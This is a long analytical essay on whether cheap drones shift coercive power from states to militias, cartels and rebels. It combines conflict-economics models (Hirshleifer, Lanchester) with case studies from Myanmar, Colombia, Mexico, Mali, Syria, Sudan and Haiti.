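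The model may also behave in ways that nobody ordered, and its owner can't fix that with higher pay or a stricter contract. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges worried that AI remained unpredictable whatever its maker intended.

A private force can avoid depending on most suppliers by using simple radios, several brands of drone and software that it maintains itself. This reduces performance and requires more engineers, whose loyalty then matters. The trade-off looks best for a group that only wants to hurt an opponent, because it can attack with cheap drones from many sellers. To control a town, it would also need soldiers or police, who can still desert, bargain and loot.

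## Whether cheap weapons favour small forces

Cheaper drones might shift power from states to small armed groups. The idea that cheap weapons spread power is older than drones. Ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell complained in *You and the Atom Bomb* that hardly anyone had asked how difficult atomic weapons were to make. He suggested as a general rule that an age whose dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make tends towards despotism, but that when the weapon is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance".

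Orwell thought that tanks, battleships and bombers favoured governments, while muskets, rifles and hand grenades favoured ordinary people. Almost any country could make a flintlock musket, and he thought it had made the American and French revolutions possible. Breech-loading rifles were more complex but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. Later weapons needed so much industry that, by his count, only five states could wage a major war in 1939 and only three in 1945. He thought the trend might reverse if someone discovered a way of fighting that did not depend on huge concentrations of factories.

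Orwell expected exceptions to his rule, and he added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". The rule also leaves out money. The East India Company built a despotic government in Bengal with muskets, which Orwell listed as democratic weapons, because it could pay tens of thousands of men to carry them.

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski focused on how many people a ruler needed to carry the weapons. His *Military Organization and Society* (1954) built on the work of Weber and the Italian theorist Gaetano Mosca, as Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005) notes. Andreski called the proportion of a population that serves in its armed forces the military participation ratio, and argued that a high ratio tends to reduce inequality. Rulers who need most of the men to fight have to offer them something in return, but have less reason to do so when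 a small professional force is enough.

Military service does not always bring large rewards. Stalin mobilised tens of millions of soldiers and gave them few new rights. Yagil Levy attributes such differences to "convertibility", a group's ability to turn the power it gains from military service into rights and other rewards in civilian life. Andreski's idea therefore describes a bargaining position that soldiers may or may not be able to use. In *Drafting restraint*, Margulies finds that evidence for a related claim, that conscription makes governments more reluctant to use force, is inconclusive at best.

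In *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, the economist Noah Smith (2014) forecast what would happen if rulers no longer needed soldiers. In the version published by Quartz, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, he argued that guns had let farmers with two weeks' training defeat noblemen who had trained all their lives. Rulers then had to motivate large numbers of people, and even Stalin and Mao needed some popular support. Smith expected that once robots cost less than infantry at any scale, a rich few would be able to do whatever they wanted to everyone else. He compared these few to governments that live on oil revenue and spend heavily on preventing revolt.

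Smith's history is too simple, since English archers and Swiss infantry were beating armoured horsemen before most foot soldiers had guns. In late 2025 he called his forecast "utterly vindicated" in Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society*. The dominance of drones in Ukraine has vindicated the military part, but the political part remains untested because drone forces still need tens of thousands of people. Smith also notes there that Europeans had firearms by the 1400s, but gunpowder armies reached hundreds of thousands of men only in the 1600s, once states could tax and borrow more. This suggests that organisation mattered as much as the gun.

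Orwell's rule implies that a drone as cheap as a rifle should help ordinary people, whereas Smith expects it to help the rich. They disagree because a robot might be as cheap as a musket but need hardly anybody to operate it. Each musket needed a man to carry it, so muskets favoured whoever had the most supporters. With robots, a militia with many poor supporters would lose its main advantage over a rich company with few.

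### Hirshleifer's model

*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, offers a more precise way to think about strong and weak forces. It deals with rivals who have no ruler above them, including gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, gold miners fighting claim jumpers, and male elephant seals. Hirshleifer calls these situations anarchy rather than chaos because rivals can sometimes coexist for a long time.

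The model rests on one formula:

p₁ / p₂ = (F₁ / F₂)ᵐ

F₁ and F₂ are the two sides' fighting efforts, and p₁ and p₂ are their shares of success, which add up to 1. A share of success can mean either a side's probability of winning everything or the proportion of the prize it ends up with. The exponent m, called the decisiveness, measures how strongly an advantage in force turns into an advantage in results (Hirshleifer, 2000, *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*). Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, took the formula from Gordon Tullock, who had used it to study contests for political favours.

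Suppose a militia spends $10 million on fighting and a state spends $1 billion. The ratio of their efforts is 0.01. At m = 0.5, the ratio of their success is the square root of that, 0.1, so the militia's share is 0.1 divided by 1.1, or about 9 per cent.

| Militia's share of success | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia spends $10 million, state spends $1 billion | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
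| Weapons cost half as much for both | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| The militia's money buys ten times as much force per dollar | 24% | 9% | 1% |

Decisiveness also affects whether rivals can coexist. A group's land and people supply the resources for its next round of fighting, so gaining ground lets it fight harder. Suppose two groups devote the same fraction of their resources to fighting, and one starts with 60 per cent of the territory. At m = 0.5, its share falls to 55 per cent and then 52.5 per cent over two rounds, approaching an even split. At m = 2, its share rises to 69, 84 and then 96 per cent over three rounds. In general, the stronger side's lead shrinks when m is below 1, which lets both groups survive, but when m is above 1 the lead grows until one side has nearly everything.

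Low decisiveness is not enough for coexistence, because each group also needs enough income to survive. It may not be necessary either. Hirshleifer treated each group as a single decision-maker, but members of a real group may prefer to let others do the fighting. When Hausken (2006) included this problem in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, rivals could coexist even at high decisiveness. A company that owns its machines is closer to Hirshleifer's single decision-maker than a militia is, because machines cannot choose to let others fight. If Hausken is right, replacing fighters with machines might make coexistence less stable.

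Nobody has a reliable estimate of m for drone warfare, and it probably differs between the levels of coercive power. A raid on an oil depot needs only a few drones to get through, so a weak attacker can succeed quite often. Holding a town against an army takes much longer, which gives the larger force more time to use its advantage in numbers. Trenches and machine guns made force superiority less decisive on the Western Front in the First World War, and the zones watched by drones in Ukraine seem to have a similar effect. But Smith suggests that the side whose economy produces more drones might eventually win such a stalemate, which would again favour the larger force.

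### When everyone's weapons get cheaper

The second row of the table contradicts a simple version of Orwell's rule. If weapons cost half as much, the militia can buy twice as many, and so can the state. The state still has 100 times as much force as the militia, whatever the value of m.

This assumes that both sides spend their money in the same way. In practice, a militia might spend $8 million of its $10 million on weapons, while the state spends only $300 million of its $1 billion on them and most of the rest on wages. Halving the price of weapons would then increase the militia's force by 80 per cent and the state's by 30 per cent. At m = 1, the militia's share would rise slightly, from 1 to about 1.4 per cent.

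Cheaper weapons could even hurt the militia. In his 1989 paper, Hirshleifer proposed an alternative formula in which success depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. He thought it suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors, where the losing side need not lose everything. That description fits guerrilla war well. Halving the price of weapons doubles the gap between the two forces, so under this formula the militia's share would fall from 0.7 per cent to about 0.005 per cent.

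A poor group can still do better than its budget suggests when its opponent has other uses for money. Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict* sets out Hirshleifer's basic model, with m equal to 1. Each side divides its resources between fighting and production, and the two then share the combined output according to how much each put into fighting. If one side is less than three times as rich as the other, both spend the same amount on fighting and end up with equal incomes, a result Hirshleifer called the "paradox of power". If the difference in wealth is larger, the poorer side spends everything on fighting and narrows the gap but does not close it.

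Suppose a militia has $10 million in resources and the state has $1 billion. The militia spends all of its money on fighting, but the state's best response is to spend only about $90 million, because beyond that point it would lose more production than it protected. The militia then takes about 10 per cent of the output, although it has only about 1 per cent of the resources. A government that feared for its survival would spend more than $90 million, so this result fits banditry or extortion better than a rebellion aimed at the capital.

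### What could help the smaller side

A fall in prices helps a small force more when it lets that force afford a new kind of weapon. Suppose the smallest useful air force costs $500 million. The state has one, and a militia with $10 million cannot attack from the air. If a drone unit that can do some of the same work costs $1 million, the militia gains the ability to attack from the air, while the state only adds to what it already had. In Hirshleifer's ratio formula, a side that makes no effort gets nothing if its opponent makes any, so the first few drones can matter far more than the next few hundred.

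A small force also gains if defending against its weapon costs more than using it. In early 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iran attacked the Gulf states with missiles and Shahed drones. The Egmont Institute puts the cost of a Shahed at about $50,000 and that of a Patriot interceptor missile at about $4 million, so a defender who fires one Patriot at each drone spends about 80 times as much as the attacker. The institute estimates that this ratio ranges from 20 to 600 across different interceptors. On 10 March a drone strike on the Ruwais industrial complex in Abu Dhabi caused a fire, and the oil company shut down a refinery that can process 922,000 barrels a day.

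The state is 100 times as rich as the militia, so it could just afford an 80-to-1 cost disadvantage, but only once. With $10 million, the militia could buy 200 Shaheds if it found a seller and spent nothing on crews or launchers. Firing one Patriot at each would cost the state $800 million of its $1 billion, and it would need 200 missiles in stock. Firing two at each would cost $1.6 billion, which is more than it has.

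A cheaper interceptor changes the calculation. Ukraine has developed interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 each, 200 of them would cost $1 million, a tenth of what the militia spent on its attack. Some would miss, and the defender would still need radar and trained crews, but the attacker would lose its cost advantage. Smith expects bullets and eventually lasers to make defence cheaper still. Orwell's condition applies here, because how much a cheap weapon helps the weak depends on how much it costs to stop.

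### Numbers against quality

A small force needs much better machines to make up for its size, according to the square law that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War. Under this law, a force's fighting strength equals the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. For example, a force with 100 machines can match an enemy with 300 only if each of its machines is nine times as effective as each of the enemy's, because 9 × 100² equals 300².

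Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy. If the 100 machines were only four times as effective, the enemy would destroy all of them and have about 224 of its 300 left. A militia outnumbered ten to one would need machines 100 times as effective to fight on equal terms. Hirshleifer treats Lanchester's law as the extreme case of his own formula, with m rising to infinity, because the stronger side is certain to win under Lanchester's law.

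The square law assumes that every unit can see and fire at the enemy, and switches to a new target as soon as it destroys one. It therefore fails in an ambush or a narrow street, where most of the larger force cannot fire, and against fighters who hide. When two forces fire blindly into an area, more units also give the enemy more to hit, so a force's strength grows in proportion to its numbers rather than to their square. The law does not describe small attack drones well either, because each is destroyed in its own attack and most never fire at another drone. The cost per successful hit is a better guide for these drones.

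Lanchester's law can fail completely in rebellions. In the model in *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (2011), the outcome depends on how the population divides between the two sides and how well each force fights in friendly and hostile areas, not on how many fighters each side starts with. A side that fights well only among its own supporters can avoid defeat but can at best reach a stalemate. A small rebel movement with wide support could therefore hold out against a larger force, but a company that has machines and no supporters would gain little from this effect.

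### Who makes the drones

Ukraine's production shows how many drones a long war between armies requires. The Egmont Institute reports an expected output of seven million in 2026, more than 19,000 a day. It also puts monthly deliveries to Ukraine's forces at 200,000, or 2.4 million a year, so the seven million looks more like a target than a count of drones that reach the front. The militia's $10 million would buy 20,000 small attack drones at roughly $500 each, which is about one day of Ukraine's planned production. Even if most of them missed, they could badly hurt a weak government, but the militia could not match a mobilised state for long.

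Orwell's question about how difficult a weapon is to manufacture has different answers for assembling a small drone and for making its parts. A workshop can assemble one in a few hours from a frame, motors, a battery, a camera and a few circuit boards. Making those parts in large numbers is much harder, and China dominates production of many of them and of the battery cells and magnets that go into them. Smith thinks China may be the only country that has mastered every part of the supply chain, and that it could out-produce the rest of the world.

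Ukraine has tried to reduce this dependence. In March 2025 the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy delivered 1,000 first-person-view drones that it said were made entirely from Ukrainian components. But a factory that makes its own motors may still need Chinese magnets, and 1,000 drones are a tiny fraction of what Ukraine uses.

Dependence on China is probably a bigger problem for an army than for a small militia. An army that wants a million motors cannot easily hide the order from a government that enforces export controls, while a militia that wants 200 can buy them from hobby shops. A United Nations report cited by the Egmont Institute found that Islamic State's West Africa branch was importing spare parts commercially and assembling drones locally. Drones therefore resemble Orwell's smuggled rifles for a group that needs hundreds, but an army that needs millions depends on the heavy industry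 that he thought favoured powerful states.

### The Gilli argument

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued that drones would not spread easily, for two reasons. Building advanced drones takes laboratories, test sites and experience that a country cannot simply borrow from other industries. Using them in war also takes trained organisations and support such as communications, bases and analysts who can interpret the footage.

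Gilli and Gilli examined surveillance drones, advanced unmanned combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle before diving onto a target. They found that even rich countries such as Britain, France and Germany had struggled to develop or adopt these systems. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare* (2016), a shorter version for The Diplomat, they concluded that drones were unlikely to redistribute military power between countries.

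The argument about industry has held up badly for small drones. Makers of phones, toys and racing drones had already developed most of the necessary parts, so Ukrainian workshops could borrow from other fields. The Gillis were writing about much more sophisticated aircraft, but cheap drones proved effective enough to dominate a major war.

Countries that could not build larger armed drones have often bought them. According to the Egmont Institute, Ethiopia acquired Turkish, Iranian and Chinese drones during the Tigray war of 2020–22, and Turkey's defence exports to Ethiopia rose from almost nothing to $60 million in a year. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have also bought Turkish TB2 drones. Drones therefore spread faster than the Gillis expected. But these buyers were governments fighting insurgents, so the weapons strengthened states against smaller forces.

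*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), a later article by the Gillis and three other scholars, concentrates on whether drones work without support. It studies the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and argues that air defences and electronic warfare can defeat drones, and that the outcome depends on which side is better at hiding its own forces and finding the enemy's. The argument about hiding and finding fits the war in Ukraine well. Russian soldiers now advance in twos and threes to avoid being seen, and both armies spend much of their effort on jamming and on hunting drone crews. The article's title looks dated, however, because drones have changed how both armies fight there.

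The claims about organisation and infrastructure have also held up, since both armies still rely on large support crews and satellite connections. A militia can avoid much of this reliance by making short, simple attacks. For a longer campaign, it can get trainers, intelligence and communications from a state sponsor, as long as the sponsor keeps providing them.

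## Militias, rebels and cartels with drones: the record so far

In the five years to December 2025, 469 non-state armed groups used drones in at least one attack, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. These figures come from *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), a review by ACLED, which records political violence around the world. The groups include insurgents, militias, gangs and drug cartels, and they flew drones in at least 17 countries in 2025.

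More armed groups were getting drones, but states were also becoming more involved in violence. According to the same review, government forces took direct part in 74 per cent of the world's violent events in 2025, the highest share since ACLED's coverage became global six years earlier.

Neither number shows who was winning. The 74 per cent covers all violence, with or without drones, including battles between armies and militias, so armed groups probably took part in far more than the remaining 26 per cent. The share would also rise if a government was losing territory and fighting hard to get it back.

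### What a count of attacks leaves out

In the total of 469, a gang that dropped one grenade in 2021 counts the same as an insurgent army that attacks every week. Myanmar may also account for much of the total, because its resistance alone consists of hundreds of armed groups, according to ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025).

ACLED's counts of attacks have a different weakness. They miss many drones used in fighting over towns, because ACLED records one event when several drones hit the same place on the same day, and records only the battle when drones strike during ground fighting. ACLED recorded just over 2,100 drone strike events by Myanmar's resistance between December 2021 and mid-2025. But Arnold (2026) writes in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* that drones probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs in a single offensive.

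Different organisations also get very different totals. ADF Magazine, which US Africa Command publishes, reports nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents across Africa in 2025. La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026) cites ACLED data showing about 80 that year by the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM alone. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) places more than 90 per cent of non-state drone attacks in the Middle East and North Africa, yet also calls Myanmar the most active drone war after Ukraine. Both claims can be true only if they count different things. Trends within one dataset are more reliable than comparisons between two, but neither measures what each group gained by using drones.

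### Colombia and Mexico

In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333 (The Guardian, *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount*, 2026). The counts may differ partly because ACLED merges strikes. The ministry also hears about attacks on its own troops that never reach the news. Between 2024 and 2025, attacks rose about fourfold in ACLED's data and more than fivefold in the ministry's.

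Almost all of Colombia's major armed groups are thought to have armed drones. They used drones in 12 municipalities in 2024 and 41 in 2025, out of about 1,100 in the country. Most attacks hit police, army patrols and rival groups, but ACLED also recorded a sharp rise in attacks that affected civilians. In January 2026 the ELN, a guerrilla army founded in the 1960s, and fighters who still use the name of the FARC claimed seven attacks on police and military units.

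These groups can now strike state bases more often and in more places, but there is little sign that they have gained territory by using drones. Guerrillas and traffickers taxed coca and settled disputes in parts of the Colombian countryside for decades before 2023. Drones therefore cannot explain that control, though they may make it more dangerous for the police to return.

Mexico's cartels have used drones for longer, but the recorded death toll is low. NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found 221 incidents between 2021 and 2025. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026) reports that 27 of them were fatal and that 77 people died. Mexico had roughly 30,000 homicides in most of those years, so recorded drone deaths were a tiny fraction of the total.

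Deaths may be a poor measure of the attacks' effects, however, because a death toll leaves out families who leave their village after an explosion or start paying extortion. The cartels mostly attacked civilians, village self-defence forces and rivals. They attacked police and soldiers less often, but those attacks seemed to be increasing.

It is also hard to say which cartels matter most, because NCITE could not attribute 136 of the 221 incidents to a particular group. It linked 42 to the Jalisco New Generation Cartel and about 28 to La Nueva Familia Michoacana. Attacks linked to La Nueva Familia Michoacana rose from 6 in 2023 to 20 in 2024 and fell to 2 in 2025, but 15 of the 20 took place within 72 hours in March 2024, so the change mostly reflects one cluster of attacks rather than a yearly trend.

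Cartels rarely need to hold a place against a determined army. They usually control towns with gunmen, money and compliant officials, in areas that the state has left alone or shares with them. Drones help them frighten people there and fight other cartels, but these uses don't show whether cartels could keep the army out.

### Myanmar's resistance and the army that copied it

Drones had a much larger effect on territory in Myanmar. The army seized power in February 2021 and violently suppressed the protests that followed. Many protesters then formed armed groups and allied with ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades. They faced about 350,000 troops with jets and artillery, but the new groups had few guns and little ammunition.

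Resistance fighters first used drones in December 2021, and the technology then spread rapidly. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, attributes this spread to commercial components, freely available information and loose networks through which groups shared lessons. The army was slow to respond because it already controlled the air and saw little use for cheap commercial drones.

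On 27 October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies launched Operation 1027. The alliance captured most of northern Shan State, on the Chinese border, and other groups followed with their own offensives. Arnold reports that the resistance took nearly a hundred towns in the first eight months of 2024 and held over 40 per cent of the country by the end of that year. He cites a BBC estimate that the army had stable control of only 21 per cent.

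Arnold calls drones essential to these victories because they let the resistance bomb fortified bases that it had no aircraft or artillery to attack. He also credits the alliance's preparation, the heavy weapons it captured along the way and the exhaustion of an army that had been losing men for almost three years. Infantry overran most of the bases after the bombing. ACLED describes one exception, the town of Shadaw, which resistance fighters captured without a firefight or any casualties. In Falam, where the army kept its jammers on, fighters had to take the last base with small arms.

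The army then copied the resistance, buying 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China in mid-2024 and setting up a drone directorate that July. It also installed Chinese and Russian jammers at most of its major bases and asked China to stop drone parts from reaching the resistance. ACLED found that the price resistance groups paid for an agricultural drone rose from about $3,000 in 2023 to around $6,250 later. Since late 2024 the resistance has carried out fewer drone strikes, and the army has carried out many more.

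People were just as important to the army's recovery. It began conscription in February 2024, and its offensives in 2025 used more than 70,000 new conscripts. Between June and August 2025 it retook several strategic towns and reopened key highways, but Arnold notes that it had not recovered most of the towns it had lost. He concludes that drones cannot replace the soldiers an unpopular army would need to hold that territory.

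Neither force has secured a lasting advantage since then. In September 2026 the resistance attacked a heavily guarded air base beside Mandalay's international airport. According to AP's *Myanmar resistance group says it hit a military air base*, the military said it had intercepted all six drones, but the civilian airport still closed for two days. In November the army turned to small attack drones in Karen State, on the Thai border. Resistance officials quoted in Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026) said the army had suffered heavy infantry losses there and Thailand had complained about stray shells.

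The resistance has found governing harder than capturing towns. Some ethnic armies have run schools, courts and taxes in their home areas for many years, and newer groups have tried to do the same. The army uses airstrikes to disrupt this work, even in places it cannot govern itself. It carried out 1,134 airstrikes in the first five months of 2025, compared with 197 in the same months of 2023. ACLED reports that attacks on clinics, markets and schools hinder the resistance's efforts to build lasting administrations.

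Many of the Myanmar army's aircraft are also cheap, and some still carry people. The Guardian's *How paragliding soldiers carrying bombs rain destruction on Myanmar's villages* (2026) reports that ACLED recorded two incidents involving powered paragliders in 2024 and 353 in 2025.

### Kidal, captured and lost

Rebels in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, adopted drones later and on a smaller scale. JNIM made its first recorded drone strike in September 2023, then fewer than ten in 2024 and about 80 in 2025. Soha's *Phiến quân JNIM gây thương vong nặng nề cho lính đánh thuê* (2026) gives 96 for 2026 up to mid-November, without saying who counted them. At that rate, the year's total would be about 110, and growth would have slowed from roughly eightfold in 2025 to about a third in 2026.

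In *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) analysed 245 drone incidents in seven countries up to July 2026. They found that JNIM had shown no new capability for over a year, and they think a shortage of drones, more than a lack of skill, limits the damage the region's armed groups can do.

JNIM's ally in Mali, the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), makes fewer attacks but has more skilled pilots. It is a separatist movement led by Tuaregs, a people of the Sahara. In Reuters' *En Afrique, des insurgés guidés par l'Ukraine combattent avec des drones*, its spokesman says that Ukrainians trained its members in a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. La Nouvelle Tribune cites a CNN report that about fifteen Ukrainian specialists were working with the FLA in 2026, and that one of them said he had helped capture the city of Kidal. The FLA denies that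 Ukrainians take a direct part in its operations, and Ukraine denies supporting armed groups in the region. Ukraine has an obvious motive to help the FLA, which fights Russian troops.

JNIM and the FLA attacked cities and bases across Mali on 25 April 2026. The Malian army and Russia's Africa Corps abandoned Kidal, which ACLED's *Héni Nsaibia on fall of Kidal as a turning point* (2026) called a major strategic setback. Drones hit the control station in Kidal for the army's Turkish-made drones, but ground forces also attacked the city from several directions. Mali's defence minister died the same day in a suicide vehicle bombing. Government forces largely repelled the attacks around the capital, Bamako, according to Global Initiative's *Coordinated attacks in Mali shift territorial control and realign illicit economies* (2026).

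The government and its Russian allies responded mainly with air and drone strikes. Reuters' *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* reports that these rose from just under seven a week to nearly sixteen after April, and deaths from just under 25 a week to more than 60. The researchers who analysed the figures warned that civilian deaths would help the insurgents recruit.

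On 6 October government forces retook Kidal after heavy bombing. The FLA said it had withdrawn to save its men and equipment. It had held the city for a little over five months but lost it once the state made a serious attempt to recover it. The government's advance later stalled farther north, and by early November it had not reached the rebel-held towns near the Algerian border.

JNIM governs some areas in a harsh, limited way. RFI's *Mali* (2026) cites local sources who said an imam in central Mali was shot dead in his field in November for refusing to pay zakat, a religious tax JNIM demands. JNIM fighters had also gone from school to school, ordering each to close. JNIM's 2025 agreement with the FLA required the separatists to accept rule under Islamic law, according to Small Wars Journal's *JNIM's Mali Offensive and the Limits of Counterterrorism in the Sahel* (2026).

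Drones do not explain JNIM's rule. Mali already had 1,300 closed schools in the autumn of 2020, three years before JNIM's first drone strike, though the official figure does not separate schools that JNIM closed from others. Armed men within what Mann calls the control radius collect the tax and close the schools. Drones probably help them indirectly, by making it riskier for soldiers to stay in small outposts nearby.

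### How Hayat Tahrir al-Sham became a government

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group in north-western Syria, went further than any of these groups. Its forces and their allies left Idlib province on 27 November 2024 and took Aleppo, one of Syria's largest cities, within days. They entered Damascus on 8 December, and President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia. HTS's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became interim president in January 2025, and the group formally dissolved itself.

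HTS's drone unit attacked armoured vehicles and command posts during the offensive. These attacks weakened Assad's army, but it was already close to collapse. Its conscripts were badly paid and many left their posts. Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had severely weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had helped keep Assad in power. Drones may have sped up the advance, but it would be difficult to show that HTS would have failed without them.

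HTS had learned to govern long before it captured the capital. From 2017 it ran much of Idlib through a civilian administration with ministries and courts, and it earned money from taxes and a border crossing with Turkey. Governing Idlib also gave it trained officials and time to reorganise its fighters. It kept its hold there partly because Turkish troops stationed in Idlib helped to deter Assad from attacking after a ceasefire in 2020.

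The Syrian case supports Mann's view that an armed group can gain political power by changing how it is organised. It is weaker evidence about drones, because the government fell in eleven days, too quickly to adapt to them. Myanmar's army lost ground far more slowly and lasted long enough to learn how to counter drones.

### Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

The Sudanese government created the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) as a state force in 2013, largely from militias it had used against rebels in the western region of Darfur. It put the RSF under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, a former militia commander known as Hemedti. In April 2023 a dispute about how soon the army would absorb the RSF turned into a war between the two. Two months later, Prigozhin mutinied over a similar threat to his control of Wagner.

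Unlike Prigozhin, Hemedti did not depend on the government he was fighting. His family and the RSF had made money from gold, and the force had foreign supporters. It seized most of the capital, Khartoum, lost it to the army in March 2025, and in October captured El Fasher, the army's last major city in Darfur, after a siege of about eighteen months. It also declared a rival government that year. The RSF clearly had serious coercive power, since it took cities from a national army and kept them for years, but it had tens of thousands of fighters and did not rely on machines for that power.

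The RSF depends on outsiders for its advanced drones. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) reports that ACLED traces the supply to networks linked to the United Arab Emirates that run through Ethiopia, Chad and Libya. The Emirates deny arming the RSF. The army gets its drone technology from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt. In May 2025 long-range drones struck Port Sudan, hundreds of kilometres from the front, and the army blamed the RSF. If its outside supplies stopped, the RSF might lose the ability to strike at this distance but keep its fighters and much of its territory.

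Drones have made the war far deadlier. Drone attacks killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, 600 per cent more than in 2024. The number of attacks rose by 81 per cent, so deaths per recorded attack almost quadrupled. These figures include both forces' drones, so they do not show how many people the RSF's drones killed. Across all types of attack, ACLED attributes more than 4,200 civilian deaths to the RSF in the first eleven months of 2025, more than to any other non-state group.

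### Who was flying the drones

Nearly all of these groups' drone attacks seem to have been remotely piloted. ACLED's published totals do not separate autonomous attacks from piloted ones, but jamming has worked in Myanmar, which is good indirect evidence because jamming would matter much less if the drones could finish an attack without a pilot. Many commercial drones can hold their position or fly home automatically, and some longer-range ones may follow a preset route, but these features make them partly autonomous at most.

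In March 2026 the FLA sent about 25 drones against a military camp at Gao airport. Lyammouri and Milnes call this a swarm because news reports did, but they note that it did not meet the definitions used by NATO and the US Department of Homeland Security, which require the drones to be autonomous and to communicate with each other in flight.

Lyammouri has also said that armed groups in the Sahel use AI tools to help drones avoid detection and jamming, and to produce training material and propaganda, according to Al Jazeera's *Are drones, AI making it harder to fight armed groups*. The claim about training material and propaganda is easy to believe, because anyone with a computer can run a published language model. The claim about drones needs more evidence. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024)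 treated AI in armed groups' drones as a future danger, and that still seems a fair description two years later.

Armed groups in the Sahel have improved at using drones mainly by training people. Lyammouri and Milnes classified about 71 per cent of the drone operators in documented attacks as basic in 2024, and 43 per cent in 2025. A group that depends on skilled pilots can lose them to enemy strikes or to a rival. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) reports that an FLA officer linked to the group's drone operations joined JNIM in 2024.

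### Territory, casualties and the time states needed

| Group | Hurting an opponent | Holding ground against a state | Governing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar's resistance | Large gain from drones, smaller since 2024 | Large gain in 2023–24, partly lost in 2025 | Runs some areas under air attack |
| Colombian armed groups | Fast-growing gain | No clear gain | Rural control older than the drones |
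| Mexican cartels | Gain mainly against civilians and rivals | No clear gain | Local control that rests on gunmen and money |
| JNIM and the FLA | Large gain | Kidal for five months, other northern towns for longer | Taxes and rules that armed men enforce |
| Hayat Tahrir al-Sham | Some gain in a short offensive | Drones helped, but the army was collapsing | Idlib from 2017, then Syria |
| Rapid Support Forces | Long reach with a sponsor's help | Most of Darfur by late 2025, mainly with fighters | Rival government from 2025 |

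Allen (2026) argues in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* that cheaper drones have given non-state groups an advantage. The evidence supports this almost everywhere when it comes to hurting an opponent. The clearest case of an advantage in fighting for territory is Myanmar, followed by northern Mali, and the groups in both places already had experienced fighters and years of local knowledge. Drones in Colombia and Mexico have mostly increased the number of attacks and casualties.

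How quickly a state responded depended on when it took the threat seriously. Myanmar's army began buying commercial drones in large numbers about two and a half years after the first resistance strikes, but only about eight months after Operation 1027 began. It retook its first important towns roughly a year after the purchase. Mali's government recovered Kidal in less than six months. In Colombia, attacks were still rising steeply in 2025, two years after the first ACLED recorded.

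States recovered ground without necessarily learning to stop drones. Mali retook Kidal with bombs and troops while many of its bases remained almost defenceless against drones. Lyammouri and Milnes found that defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten of their 245 incidents. Myanmar invested in jamming as well as in attack. Both governments also relied on Russia, and Myanmar's relied on China too, which could supply its army while restricting its enemies' purchases. A poor government without such a partner might take much longer to recover lost ground.

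## Killing at a distance and governing territory: a company's drones in Haiti

By early 2025 gangs had almost taken over Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince. The government had too few police to drive them out, so it hired Vectus Global to attack them with drones. The company, run by Blackwater founder Erik Prince, has worked in Haiti since March 2025. In under eleven months the campaign killed about 1,200 people, roughly sixteen times the 77 that Mexican cartels' drones are known to have killed in five years.

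Haiti has not held an election for ten years. After gunmen murdered President Jovenel Moïse in July 2021, gangs spread until they held, by United Nations estimates, 80 to 90 per cent of the capital. Henry Wooster, the senior American diplomat in Haiti, estimated in February 2026 that the gangs had 12,000 armed members, about 3,000 of them especially dangerous (Miami Herald, *‘We have full-scale urban warfare going on’*). The police had about 6,000 people on their books, but 400 or fewer did most of the fighting.

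### The company's contract

Vectus works with a task force set up by Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, which includes some Haitian police. Coto (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the company would send nearly 200 people from various countries under a one-year deal. Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) gives the same number for December 2026. Reuters' *Trump ally Erik Prince plans to keep personnel in Haiti* (2025) cites a source who expected several hundred, including snipers and intelligence specialists, with helicopters and boats. The figure of nearly 200 has better support.

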